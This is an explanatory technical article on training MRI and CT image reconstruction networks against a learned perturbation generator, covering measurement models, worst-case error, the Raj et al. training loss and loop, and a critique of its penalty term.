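# Training image reconstruction networks against a learned adversary network

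## Image reconstruction, worst-case inputs and the idea of a learned adversary

Image reconstruction means computing an image from indirect measurements. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), computed tomography (CT), radio astronomy and seismic surveys all depend on it. Neural networks now do this quickly and often produce better images than the older mathematical methods. But a change to the measurements too small for anyone to notice can spoil the image a network produces. One defence is to train the reconstruction network against a second network that learns to produce the most damaging changes.

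### The measurement model

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many directions. Each reading gives the total absorption along one line, and the readings arranged by angle and position form a picture called a sinogram. An MRI scanner records the strengths of the spatial frequencies that make up the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Engineers call this frequency data k-space. One equation describes both machines:

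y = Ax + v

Here x is the true image, written as a list of n pixel values, and y is the list of m recorded numbers. The measurement matrix A encodes the physics of the scanner, and v is noise. In CT each row of A adds up the pixels along one ray, and in MRI each row computes one spatial frequency. The equation is an idealisation. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* that A is only partly known if the patient moves during the scan.

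Scanners often record fewer measurements than the image has pixels, because a full MRI scan takes a long time and each extra CT projection adds radiation. Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, used 100 measurements for images of 784 pixels and 1,000 measurements for colour images of 12,288 values. In the first case, at least 684 independent directions of change in the image leave every noiseless measurement unchanged. The null space of the measurement matrix A is the set of all such changes, meaning every z for which Az = 0. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, describe its members as "invisible" to the imaging system.

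The null space sets a minimum worst-case error for every reconstruction method. If z lies in the null space, two possible images x and x + z give the same noiseless measurements, so any fixed procedure returns the same picture for both. The distances from that picture to the two images add up to at least the length of z, so the picture is at least half that length away from one of them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) gives a general version of this bound that allows for noise. Removing the bound requires more measurements or a narrower range of possible images, since better training cannot do it.

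The scanner records other image directions only faintly. If A shrinks a pattern to a thousandth of its size, inverting A multiplies any noise in that direction by a thousand. A matrix with such directions is ill-conditioned. CT inherently has a mild form of this problem. In *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025) show that the strength with which CT records a pattern is inversely proportional to the square root of its spatial frequency, so a pattern four times as fine is recorded half as strongly. Bhadra and colleagues include very faint directions in a "generalised" null space, because they cannot be recovered stably from the data alone either.

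### How a network fills the gap

Choosing one image among the many that fit the measurements requires some knowledge of what images look like. In older methods, a designer writes that knowledge down, for instance as a preference for images with few edges, and an algorithm searches for an image that satisfies the preference and fits the measurements. A reconstruction network f learns it from pairs of measurements y and true images x. In MRI, researchers can make these pairs from complete scans by keeping the full image as the target and discarding part of the k-space data to imitate a fast scan. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ until the output f(y; θ) is close to x on average over the pairs.

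Many designs also build A into the network. They alternate between steps that make the image agree better with y and steps in which a convolutional network removes noise and artefacts. Heckel and colleagues report that networks trained end to end, from measurement to image, took all the top places in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public contest in MRI reconstruction.

The scanner records nothing about the null-space part of a picture, so f fills in that part based on its training images. The result is often good because anatomy is regular. The training images provide the least information where a patient differs from them, such as at a lesion.

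### Perturbations and worst-case error

A perturbation δ is a change added to the measurements, so that the network receives y + δ in place of y. The budget ε is the largest size it may have, in the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Two quantities then describe a network:

- The clean error is the squared distance ‖f(y) − x‖² on unperturbed measurements, averaged over images.
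- The worst-case error is the largest value that ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² can reach for any δ within the budget, again averaged over images.

At ε = 0 the two are equal. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, kept the squared budget in their MRI experiments below 3% of the average squared size of the noiseless measurements, so the budget itself was below about 17% of their root-mean-square size.

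Random noise of the same size usually does much less harm. Evenly spread noise puts, on average, only 1/m of its squared length into any one direction, while a worst-case perturbation can put all of it into the direction that f amplifies most. With 1,000 measurements, the worst-case perturbation's component in that direction is about 32 times as large. A scanner is unlikely to produce that exact perturbation by accident, but the worst-case error matters because it limits the error from every disturbance of the given size, including non-random ones such as a slightly wrong A.

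Researchers disagree about how specific this weakness is to neural networks. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, show small perturbations that ruin the output of AUTOMAP, an early MRI reconstruction network, while a classical method based on sparsity stays stable on the same inputs. But those perturbations were found by searching for inputs that break the network, so the classical method had the easier test. A fair comparison needs a separate search against each method. Krainovic and colleagues cite work in which classical methods are similarly sensitive. They add that in most imaging problems the damage grows roughly in proportion to the squared size of the perturbation, though the constant may be large. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, read the literature as leaning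 towards the view that classical methods are stable and networks are not, but without a consensus.

### Standard adversarial training

If the worst-case error is what matters, one can train on it directly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the now standard formula for image classifiers, networks that assign labels to pictures. Written for reconstruction, it reads:

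min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + δ; θ) − x‖² ]

E is the average over pairs of images and measurements. The inner problem is to find, for each y, the perturbation that most increases the error of the current network. The outer problem is to change θ so that the error under these perturbations becomes small.

No one knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approximation is projected gradient search (PGD). It starts from a zero or random perturbation δ. Each step computes the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to δ and moves δ a fixed distance in the direction that increases the error fastest. If δ is then longer than ε, the step scales it back to length ε. Krainovic and colleagues set the distance moved per step to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, which lets the search reach the boundary where δ has length ε and then move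 along it. Training then holds δ fixed and updates θ as if y + δ were an ordinary measurement.

The search for a worst-case input can miss the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images and found many separate local maxima with nearly equal losses and no outliers. This suggests that a single run finds an input about as harmful as any that gradient methods can find. But they tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, and they limited the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean size of the whole change, so applying the result to reconstruction is an assumption.

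The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through f, and the search is repeated every time a training example is used. Krainovic and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes as much computation as ordinary training multiplied by the number of search steps.

### Generative adversarial networks and three meanings of "adversarial"

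The idea of replacing that search with a network borrows from the generative adversarial network (GAN), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced as a way to produce realistic data. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to tell the two kinds apart and improving the generator's ability to cause mistakes. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In theory, with enough capacity, training ends when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. In practice, the two networks must stay synchronized, because a generator that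 trains too long against an outdated discriminator can end up producing only a few different outputs.

In imaging, "adversarial" can refer to any of three arrangements, and they have different aims.

In one form of adversarial training, the reconstruction network takes the generator's place, and its training loss falls when a discriminator classifies its output as a real scan. DAGAN, an early MRI system that Heckel and colleagues describe, works this way. This training leaves the measurements unperturbed and pushes the output towards realism. A realistic image can still contradict the measurements, so Mardani and colleagues placed a layer between the two networks that forces the output to agree with the measurements.

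A regulariser can be learned by training a network to give low scores to good images and high scores to poor reconstructions, without matched pairs of the two. The learned score replaces a hand-designed regulariser, and an ordinary optimisation then searches for an image that fits y and has a low score. Schönlieb and Shumaylov discuss this method at length under the name adversarial regularisation.

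The following sections examine perturbations produced by a network. The perturbation generator G, with parameters φ, takes the measurements y and outputs a perturbation δ = G(y; φ) meant to make the error of the reconstruction network f as large as the budget permits. The error is the distance to the true image, so no part of the training judges realism. The purpose of training is to produce f, and G is no longer needed afterward, whereas a GAN is usually trained for its generator.

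### Hallucination

A network hallucinates when it adds a realistic-looking feature that is absent from the true image or removes a real one, and either error can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Buğday and colleagues reproduce one example of each: a brain scan with an extra sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface, and a knee scan that is missing the evidence of a torn meniscus. Gottschling and colleagues call the two cases false positives and false negatives.

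*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reserves "hallucination" for content that looks meaningful but that the measurements do not support, which excludes ordinary errors such as blur, missing texture and small pixel deviations. Its definition covers only content that a method introduces or amplifies, so a tear that disappears in the reconstruction counts only under the wider definition, which includes both added and removed detail. Iagaru and colleagues make "realistic-looking" precise by requiring that the true image plus the false detail belong to the set of plausible images. They concede that the boundary is still fuzzy and depends on the image's purpose.

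Such details are hard to catch because of the null space. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method's outputs always fit the measurements to within the noise level, then any detail it hallucinates changes the noiseless measurements by at most twice that level, so checking the image against the data will not expose the detail. For the same reason, a network can hallucinate without being sensitive to perturbations, because it can return the same false detail for every perturbation within the budget.

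### The 2020 proposal

Raj and colleagues proposed replacing the gradient search for worst-case perturbations with a network G that generates them. They trained G in alternation with the reconstruction network f, which learns to reconstruct images from both clean and perturbed measurements. For a simplified version of the problem with a linear f, they derived the optimal solution, a modified inverse of the measurement operator A that limits how much it amplifies directions that A records only faintly. They reported significantly better robustness than with the other training methods they compared, in experiments on small images of digits and faces and on a published low-dose CT method with anonymised clinical data.

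## Choosing what the adversary may change

Training against an adversary protects the reconstruction network f only against the kinds of perturbation the adversary can produce. Whoever sets up the training therefore has to decide what the adversary may change, and by how much. The formulas so far add δ to the measurements y, but the attack that first drew wide attention to the problem changed the image x.

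### An attack that changes the image

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They looked for three kinds of instability:

- A change to the image too small to notice causes severe artefacts in the reconstruction.
- A small but clearly visible detail, such as a tumour, blurs or disappears in the reconstruction.
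- Additional measurements make the reconstruction worse.

One test added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to check whether networks preserved visible details. Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. Deep MRI, a network trained on heart scans, reproduced them well, although its training images contained no symbols or letters. But tiny perturbations could make Deep MRI's output almost unrecognisable, so a network can withstand one kind of change and fail badly on another. Three of the five networks that accept a varying number of measurements produced worse images when given more data. Raj and colleagues addressed only the tiny perturbations.

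To find a tiny perturbation, the attack searches for an image change r that makes this quantity large:

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

The first term measures the damage, and the second penalizes the size of r with weight λ. The change affects the network's input only through A, as if the scanner had recorded the altered image x + r. According to the paper's preprint (Antun, Renna and colleagues, 2019), the search uses gradient ascent with momentum from a random starting point.

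With a penalty of this kind, the final size of the perturbation depends on λ, the step size and when the search stops. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, instead set a hard limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length to measure how the error grows with that length. Unlike Antun and colleagues, they also ran a separate search against total-variation minimisation, a classical method that favours images with few edges. They tested more than 25 networks and found some at least as robust as the classical method in every scenario they tried.

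### Three arguments for changing the measurements

Genzel and colleagues perturbed y directly. In support, they cite Raj and colleagues, who give three reasons why attacking the image can miss serious weaknesses.

**Some changes to y correspond to no change in x.** The attack can only produce measurement changes of the form Ar. In parallel-beam CT, the readings at each angle add up to the total absorption of the slice, which is the same for every angle, so no image change can match a fault that raises the readings at only one angle. MRI with several receiver coils has the same limit. One of the networks that Antun and colleagues tested uses 15 coils, each recording 15% of k-space, which makes 2.25 readings per pixel. An image of n pixels can change in only n independent ways, so no image change can produce more than half of the independent changes to those measurements. This limit doesn't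 apply to Raj and colleagues' own experiments on digits and faces. Their matrices have far fewer rows than columns and no zero singular values, so every possible δ corresponds to some image change.

**The attack misses ill-conditioning.** Raj and colleagues show this with two pixels and two readings:

A = diag(1, a), f = diag(1, 1/a)

The network f is the exact inverse of A. In this example, a = 0.1, the budget is ε = 0.2, and the whole perturbation goes into the faintly recorded pixel.

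- Image perturbation r = (0, 0.2): the scanner shrinks it to (0, 0.02), f multiplies that by ten, and the reconstruction is off by 0.2.
- Measurement perturbation δ = (0, 0.2): f multiplies it by ten, and the reconstruction is off by 2.0.

The two squared errors are 0.04 and 4. With a = 0.001, the measurement perturbation would cause an unsquared error of 200, while the image perturbation would still cause one of 0.2. An exact inverse always passes the image test, however badly it amplifies noise.

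A larger image budget scales the measurement changes equally in all directions, so it does not solve this problem. Image changes of length up to 0.2 move the measurements within an ellipse that extends 0.2 in the strong direction and only 0.02 in the faint one. To reach 0.2 in the faint direction, the image budget has to rise to 2, which also permits measurement changes of 2 in the strong direction. Ordinary sensor noise does not have this lopsided shape, because it is added after A is applied.

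The same shrinkage affects the gradient search. Each step multiplies the gradient by the transpose of A, and the resulting r then passes through A, so a step in the faint direction changes the measurements by only a² = 0.01 times the gradient in that direction. This may be why Antun and colleagues had trouble tuning their search for CT. They got it to work by replacing the transpose with filtered back-projection, a standard approximate inverse of the CT measurements.

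**The attack misses errors in A.** If the real scanner follows A + E but the network was trained assuming A, the measurements contain an extra term Ex. This term acts as a perturbation of y, possibly one that no change to the image would produce. In the two-pixel case, if the scanner records the faint pixel with strength 0.12 instead of 0.1 and that pixel has the value 1, the reading is off by 0.02 and the reconstruction by 0.2. Since Ex grows with the brightness of the image, a budget meant to cover such errors must be large enough for the brightest images.

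van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, arrive at a similar choice from probability theory. Their adversary alters the distribution of the data rather than single examples. In the standard version it may alter images and measurements together, which they consider needlessly pessimistic. They hold the distribution of images fixed and let the adversary alter only how measurements arise from a given image, which covers both noise and a wrong A. They find this less conservative than the standard version, and the advantage grows as the reconstruction problem becomes better conditioned. Their budget limits the average change over the data set, so the adversary can concentrate a large change on a few scans. A limit of ε on every δ rules that out.

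How much the choice matters depends on A. It makes no difference for single-coil MRI with the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, because AA* is then the identity (A* is the conjugate transpose of A). Every measurement change δ therefore comes from an image change of the same length, provided the image may take complex values, as MRI images do. The two adversaries then have the same options, so Raj and colleagues' objections do not affect the single-coil results of Antun and colleagues. In one of those tests, on AUTOMAP, Antun and colleagues perturbed the measurements anyway.

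With the random matrix that Raj and colleagues used for digits, the image adversary is stronger than the measurement adversary at equal ε. By a standard estimate, that matrix's singular values lie between about 1.8 and 3.8, so an image change of length ε can move the measurements by up to 3.8ε. An ε quoted for one space therefore cannot be used unchanged in the other.

### When to change the image after all

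Antun and colleagues perturbed the image because a change in x can represent a slight movement of the patient or a small difference in anatomy, which no sensor fault would produce. Another reason was that a person can look at x + r and decide whether its reconstruction is acceptable, which isn't possible with a perturbed sinogram or k-space recording.

But if r stands for real anatomy, the correct output is x + r. The formula above measures the distance to x, so it counts a faithful reconstruction of r as an error. In a test this does little harm, because r is tiny and the artefacts are large. In training it would be a mistake. A network rewarded for returning x from a scan of x + r learns to erase small differences between patients. An adversary that changes the image needs a loss with the altered image as its target:

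‖f(A(x + r)) − (x + r)‖²

Some researchers train with small inserted features in this way to stop networks from dropping lesions. Noise, scanner faults and errors in A don't change the true image, so for these it is right to perturb y and keep x as the target, as Raj and colleagues do throughout.

### Choosing the budget

Raj and colleagues describe the choice of ε as a compromise, because too large a value harms accuracy on clean measurements and too small a value gives little robustness. By trial and error, they chose ε = 2 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ε = 3 for CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits.

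These numbers mean little without the size of the measurements, which a short estimate supplies. The pixels lie between −1 and 1, so an image of 784 pixels has a length of at most √784 = 28, and one of 12,288 values at most about 111. The entries of the random matrix have variance 1/m, so on average ‖Ax‖² equals ‖x‖². Digits are mostly background at −1, which puts their length near 27. If the values in a portrait are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their mean square is one third, which gives a length of about 111/√3 ≈ 64. Hence:

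- MNIST: 2/27, or about 7% of the measurement norm
- CelebA: 3/64, or about 5%

Both figures are rough. The training loss that Raj and colleagues print penalizes the generator G when its squared output exceeds ε, which, taken literally, limits the output's length to √ε. The limits would then be 1.4 and 1.7, or about 5% and 3%. For comparison, Krainovic and colleagues used budgets of up to about 17% in MRI.

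The fraction also depends on the pixel encoding. Most of the length of 27 comes from the constant background of −1. The difference between a typical digit and a blank image has a length of only about 19, and a perturbation of length 2 is about 11% of that.

A large ε does harm because it lets the adversary make different images indistinguishable. If the measurements of two images lie less than 2ε apart, perturbations within the budget can turn both into the same y, and f then has to return a compromise between the images. In the two-pixel example, a budget of 0.2 can do this to any two images that differ only in the faint pixel, by less than 4. If that pixel is usually around 1, the budget is larger than the pixel's contribution to y, even if it is small compared with the whole of y. A robust f then has to shrink the faint pixel even on clean scans. It therefore helps to compare ε with the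 signal in the faint directions as well as with the total norm of y.

Sensor noise gives a starting value for ε. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of m readings has a length of about σ√m, so ε = 2 with 100 readings corresponds to σ = 0.2, and ε = 3 with 1,000 readings to σ ≈ 0.095. One can then adjust ε by experiment. Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025), in *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, chose a perturbation strong enough to noticeably degrade a network trained on clean data, but moderate enough that training with it preserved good results on ordinary scans. They also raised the strength gradually over the first four epochs (passes through the training data) and then lowered it to zero by the end of training. Whatever value is used in training, the test should cover several values of ε, as Raj and colleagues' did.

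### Adversaries limited to realistic changes

A Euclidean ball around y contains many perturbations that no scanner would produce. Protecting against them may reduce accuracy without any practical benefit. Several groups have therefore limited the adversary to changes that could plausibly happen.

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, attacked two networks for knee MRI: a U-Net, which cleans up a rough first image, and the end-to-end variational network, which repeatedly brings its image back into agreement with the data. They limited the noise in each coil to 2.5% of the norm of that coil's data. With 15 equally strong coils, a single limit on the total would let the adversary put almost four times as much noise into one coil. They also aimed the attack at injuries by counting only the error inside boxes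 that radiologists had drawn around them.

At a noise level of 2%, with an eighth of the usual data, a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament looked like a fresh injury in the U-Net's image and could be mistaken for an old tear in the other network's image. Genzel and colleagues had reported that such regions stay largely intact, but their attack targeted the whole image. When Morshuis and colleagues targeted the whole image, they also found much less damage to the injured region. Average image quality can therefore be high despite damage to the few pixels that matter for the diagnosis. The region used to compute the adversary's reward is a design choice, as is the adversary's budget.

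The noise in these attacks was about as strong as the scanner's thermal noise, and Morshuis and colleagues conclude that similar noise could plausibly occur in practice. Similar strength is not enough to show this, because random noise almost never points in the worst direction. Antun and colleagues offer a somewhat better argument. They added random noise with a quarter of the perturbation's norm to one of their worst cases, and the artefact remained. This suggests that harmful perturbations fill a region around the worst case, so random noise could fall inside it. But in thousands of dimensions, the probability can still be vanishingly small.

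The second attack by Morshuis and colleagues is more worrying because its worst case will happen by accident. They rotated the patient by up to 5°, trying every angle in steps of 0.1°, and turned the reconstruction back before comparing it. Rotation did less damage than noise, but in one example it made the ligament look fuzzy enough to suggest a tear, while the same rotation barely affected a complete scan. The attack varies only the angle, patients do lie at slightly different angles, and a range of angles lowered the quality substantially. Both networks were smaller than the published versions, and they left open whether the full-size ones behave the same way.

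Wattad and colleagues let the adversary change where the scanner samples k-space. In scans that record k-space line by line, they kept 80 of 320 lines, and the adversary switched eight lines between recorded and skipped. In scans along radial spokes, the adversary shifted the sample positions by one gradient step. They trained on one collection of brain scans and tested on another from low-field scanners.

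The benefit was small and uneven. Wattad and colleagues measured it in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 3 decibels (dB) corresponds to halving the squared error. With fixed line-by-line sampling, adversarial training gained 0.18 dB over clean training for a transformer and 0.10 dB for a U-Net. With fixed radial sampling, the U-Net gained 0.41 dB and the transformer lost 0.15 dB. Randomly shifted samples did better than adversarial ones in both radial cases and worse in both line-by-line cases. On new scans of the kind used in training, adversarial training lowered quality in seven of eight set-ups, by up to 1 dB. The perturbations do not reproduce any particular scanner fault, the paper adds, so "realistic" here means only that they affect the right part of the process.

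Where examples of real damage are available, a network can learn what the damage looks like. Goswami and Rajagopalan (2022), in *Robust Unpaired Single Image Super-Resolution of Faces*, did this for super-resolution, the task of computing a sharp image from a small, low-quality one. They trained a degradation network on a large collection of poor-quality photographs of faces. It takes a clean face and a list of 64 random numbers, the conditioning vector, and returns a small face with realistic blur and noise. The vector determines which degradation appears, so the attack searches for the vector that causes the largest error in the super-resolution network. Unlike the perturbation generator G, the degradation network is trained to produce realistic images that preserve the content of the originals, and only the search over the vector is adversarial.

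According to Goswami and Rajagopalan, this adversary needs no ε because the degradation network preserves the content of the face for any vector. This is true only to the extent that the network's training succeeded, and a vector far from those used in training could change the content. The collection of photographs limits the attack in place of ε, since the attack leaves out any type of damage that the photographs don't contain.

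Training on the worst vectors worked better than training on random ones. Goswami and Rajagopalan scored the results on real degraded photographs with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a set of outputs with those of clean faces (lower is better). An earlier method with random vectors scored 23.2, their network trained with PGD scored 15.6, and the same network with their own search scored 9.5. PGD was at a disadvantage, though, because it took 20 steps of 0.01, which in its usual form moves each of the 64 numbers by at most 0.2, while the new search could compare vectors whose entries differ by about 1.1 on average. The score also does not measure whether the output shows the right person, because real degraded photographs have no sharp originals for comparison.

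## Setting up and training the two networks

Raj and colleagues arrive at the perturbation generator G by way of two simpler objectives, one too slow and the other too weak.

### From a search to a network

In the slow version, every image has its own worst case:

min over θ of E [ ‖f(Ax; θ) − x‖² + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(Ax + δ; θ) − x‖² ]

The first term is the clean error, which keeps f accurate on ordinary scans. The second is the error under the worst perturbation, weighted by λ. Standard adversarial training has only the second term. The formula uses the noiseless measurements Ax, so anyone who also expects sensor noise should add it during training or allow for it in the perturbation budget.

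Because the maximum stands inside the average E, each image needs its own gradient search, which Raj and colleagues consider very costly. The weak version swaps the average and the maximum, so that a single perturbation has to serve for all images:

min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of E [ ‖f(Ax; θ) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + δ; θ) − x‖² ]

One search now covers the whole data set, but the perturbation it finds may not be the worst case for any image. Suppose f makes a pixel too bright by 1 in half of the images and too dark by 1 in the other half, and a perturbation can shift the pixel by 0.5 either way. Without a perturbation, the squared error is 1. A shared perturbation that brightens the pixel raises the error to 2.25 in the first half and lowers it to 0.25 in the second, for an average of 1.25. Perturbations chosen separately for each image raise the error to 2.25 in every image.

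A network can give each image its own perturbation without a separate search. Raj and colleagues set δ = G(Ax; φ) and maximise over the generator's parameters φ:

min over θ, max over φ with ‖G‖ ≤ ε of E [ ‖f(Ax; θ) − x‖² + λ‖f(Ax + G(Ax; φ); θ) − x‖² ]

In the example, G can learn to brighten the pixel in one half of the images and darken it in the other, provided the measurements show which half an image belongs to. The most damage G can do lies between that of the two simpler versions, because G can reproduce the shared perturbation by giving the same output for every input, and no output within the budget can do more damage than the worst case for that image.

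G's input partly determines how close it comes to the upper limit. Many images can have the same measurements, and G cannot distinguish them. For a given y, the average of ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² over those images equals ‖f(y + δ) − x̄‖² plus a constant, where x̄ is their mean. The best G therefore pushes the output away from x̄, while a gradient search that uses the true x can push the output away from x itself. Because G is needed only during training, it could take the true image as a second input. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, did something similar for classifiers by giving their attack network the correct label.

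### Earlier attack networks

The idea of a learned attacker comes from image classification. In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to alter an image so that a given classifier mislabels it. They kept the classifier's weights frozen, so only the attack improved. They compare this to style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of an artist. Other researchers in that field had already replaced a slow optimisation for each picture with a single pass through a trained network.

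Two months later, Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, trained both a generator and a classifier, alternating one update of each. The classifier's loss gave equal weight to clean and perturbed images. Hamm and Mehra described a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds, and looked for the defence that does best against the strongest response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, went back to attacking a fixed classifier and added a discriminator, as in a GAN, to make the perturbed images look real. They suggested that such a generator could speed up adversarial training.

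The closest forerunner is the method that Wang and Yu (2019) developed for classifiers in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*. Their loss has the same two terms as the one above, with a classification loss in place of the squared distance. They believed they were the first to study the joint training of an attack network and a classifier. They cite Lee and colleagues (2017), but note that the two networks in that work optimise related but different objectives, while their own two share one. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020; first circulated in 2018) treats the generator as a learned substitute for the search algorithm.

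Raj and colleagues applied the idea to image reconstruction, where the loss is a squared distance with no upper limit. This makes it harder to keep G within its budget.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) later argued for generators in classification for a different reason, which is that multi-step gradient searches tend to produce too little variety. For reconstruction, van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues have since avoided the search in another way, by converting the worst case over data distributions into an equivalent finite-dimensional problem. When the reconstruction method is learned, they solve that problem with a smoothed approximation of the distance that defines the budget.

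### The loss

A strict limit on the output of G is awkward to impose while φ changes, so Raj and colleagues replace it with a penalty. The final loss is

min over θ, max over φ of E [ ‖f(Ax; θ) − x‖² + λ₁‖f(Ax + G(Ax; φ); θ) − x‖² + λ₂ max{0, ‖G(Ax; φ)‖² − ε} ]

The first term, the clean error, depends only on θ, so it has no effect on G. Updates to θ reduce the second term, the error under the generated perturbation, and updates to φ increase it. The third term depends only on φ. It is zero when the squared length of the perturbation is at most ε, and otherwise grows with the excess.

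The weight λ₂ must be negative because training chooses φ to make the whole expression large. With a negative λ₂, every unit of excess lowers the expression, which discourages long perturbations. A positive λ₂ would reward G for breaking the limit. Most optimisation software only minimises, so in code the loss for G has all its signs reversed:

−λ₁‖f(Ax + G(Ax)) − x‖² + |λ₂| max{0, ‖G(Ax)‖² − ε}

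### The training loop

Training starts with f alone, on clean measurements. An untrained f produces almost random images, so the perturbations that G learns from it are almost random too, and Raj and colleagues report that they make f diverge. The adversarial terms come in once f reconstructs images reasonably well. From then on, each mini-batch of 128 images goes through these steps:

1. Split the mini-batch into K = 4 parts of 32 images.
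2. Hold f fixed and update G on the first part, to increase the sum of the second and third terms of the loss.
3. Run the updated G on the same 32 images and store the perturbations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other parts, each time continuing with the G from the part before.
5. Hold the 128 stored perturbations fixed and update f on the whole mini-batch, to reduce ‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ₁‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖².
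6. Carry both networks over to the next mini-batch.

G is therefore updated four times for each update of f. Because of the split, G also trains on images just before it produces perturbations for them, which makes those perturbations stronger. G therefore does more damage in training than it would on new measurements, so the training error under its perturbations is a poor measure of how well G generalises.

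In the printed algorithm, each update is a full maximisation or minimisation. Running one for every part of every mini-batch would take far too long, so an implementation would take one or a few optimiser steps instead. The algorithm also computes the stored perturbations as G(x), but G takes measurements as input everywhere else. A digit has 784 pixels and G accepts 100 numbers, so the line should read G(Ax).

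f behaves differently in training and in use because it contains batch normalisation, which rescales values using averages over the mini-batch, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. If f runs in the mode used after training while G is learning, the perturbations will fit the network that people later use.

### Settings for digits and portraits

Raj and colleagues feed Aᵀy to f instead of y. Multiplying by the transpose of A turns the list of measurements into a rough image, so f can work entirely with images. G receives y directly. It consists of fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, with ReLU functions that set negative values to zero. The last layer should have no ReLU, because a perturbation needs negative entries too.

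| | MNIST (digits) | CelebA (portraits) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 160,000 |
| Layers of f | 4 convolutional, 3 transposed convolutional | 6 convolutional, 4 transposed convolutional |
| Layers of G | 5 fully connected | 6 fully connected |
| λ₁ | 1 | 3 |
| λ₂ | −0.1 | −1 |
| ε | 2 | 3 |

They chose the two weights by experiment, aiming for the lowest worst-case error. With λ₁ = 1, the clean and perturbed errors count equally, as in the work of Lee and colleagues and of Wang and Yu. With λ₁ = 3, the perturbed error gets three quarters of the total weight.

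The optimiser is Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 0.999. β₁ determines how far back the optimiser averages past gradients, roughly the last two steps at 0.5 and the last ten at the more usual 0.9. Averaging over fewer steps makes sense when the opposing network keeps changing. Wang and Yu used the same β₁ and β₂ for the generator in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

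### Why the penalty may not hold

Writing ε² in the penalty would make it set in at a length of ε instead of √ε.

A more serious problem is that the penalty can be too weak to stop G at any length. Take a linear f and let σ be its largest gain, the most by which it stretches any change in the measurements. If G outputs a perturbation of length r in that direction, the squared error grows like σ²r² once r is large. The objective for G then gains λ₁σ²r² from the error and loses |λ₂|r² to the penalty. Whenever

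λ₁σ² > |λ₂|

a longer perturbation always raises the objective, and nothing bounds G. The critical gain is √(|λ₂|/λ₁):

- MNIST: √(0.1/1) ≈ 0.32
- CelebA: √(1/3) ≈ 0.58

The gain of an accurate linear f would exceed both values. The random matrix that Raj and colleagues used preserves lengths on average, so two images a distance d apart have measurements also about d apart, and f needs a gain of about 1 or more to map those measurements back to the images.

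A nonlinear f has the same problem. Suppose f reconstructs clean digits well. Two digits are typically about 20 apart, by a rough estimate. G can output the difference between their measurements, which turns a recording of the first digit into a recording of the second. The error term then rises by about 20² = 400, ten times as much as the penalty, which rises by about 0.1 × (400 − 2) ≈ 40. Replacing the whole digit therefore raises the objective, and no f can prevent this without losing accuracy on clean measurements. With the weights for portraits, the error term rises three times as much as the penalty.

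Even below the critical gain, G can overshoot. Let c be the part of the existing clean error that points the same way as the change G causes in the image. For a linear f, the most profitable length is

r = λ₁σc / (|λ₂| − λ₁σ²)

whenever this is greater than √ε. With the weights for digits, σ = 0.2 and c = 1 give a length of 3.3, more than twice the limit of √2 ≈ 1.41.

If G always reached its optimum, a linear f could keep the loss finite only by lowering its gain to the critical value. The ratio |λ₂|/λ₁ would then determine how robust f becomes, and ε would hardly matter. But Raj and colleagues obtained networks that resist perturbations better, so G probably stayed well short of its optimum, since it takes only a few small steps before f changes again. In that case, the learning rates also affect how large the perturbations are, so it is worth recording the length of G's output throughout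 training with the penalty.

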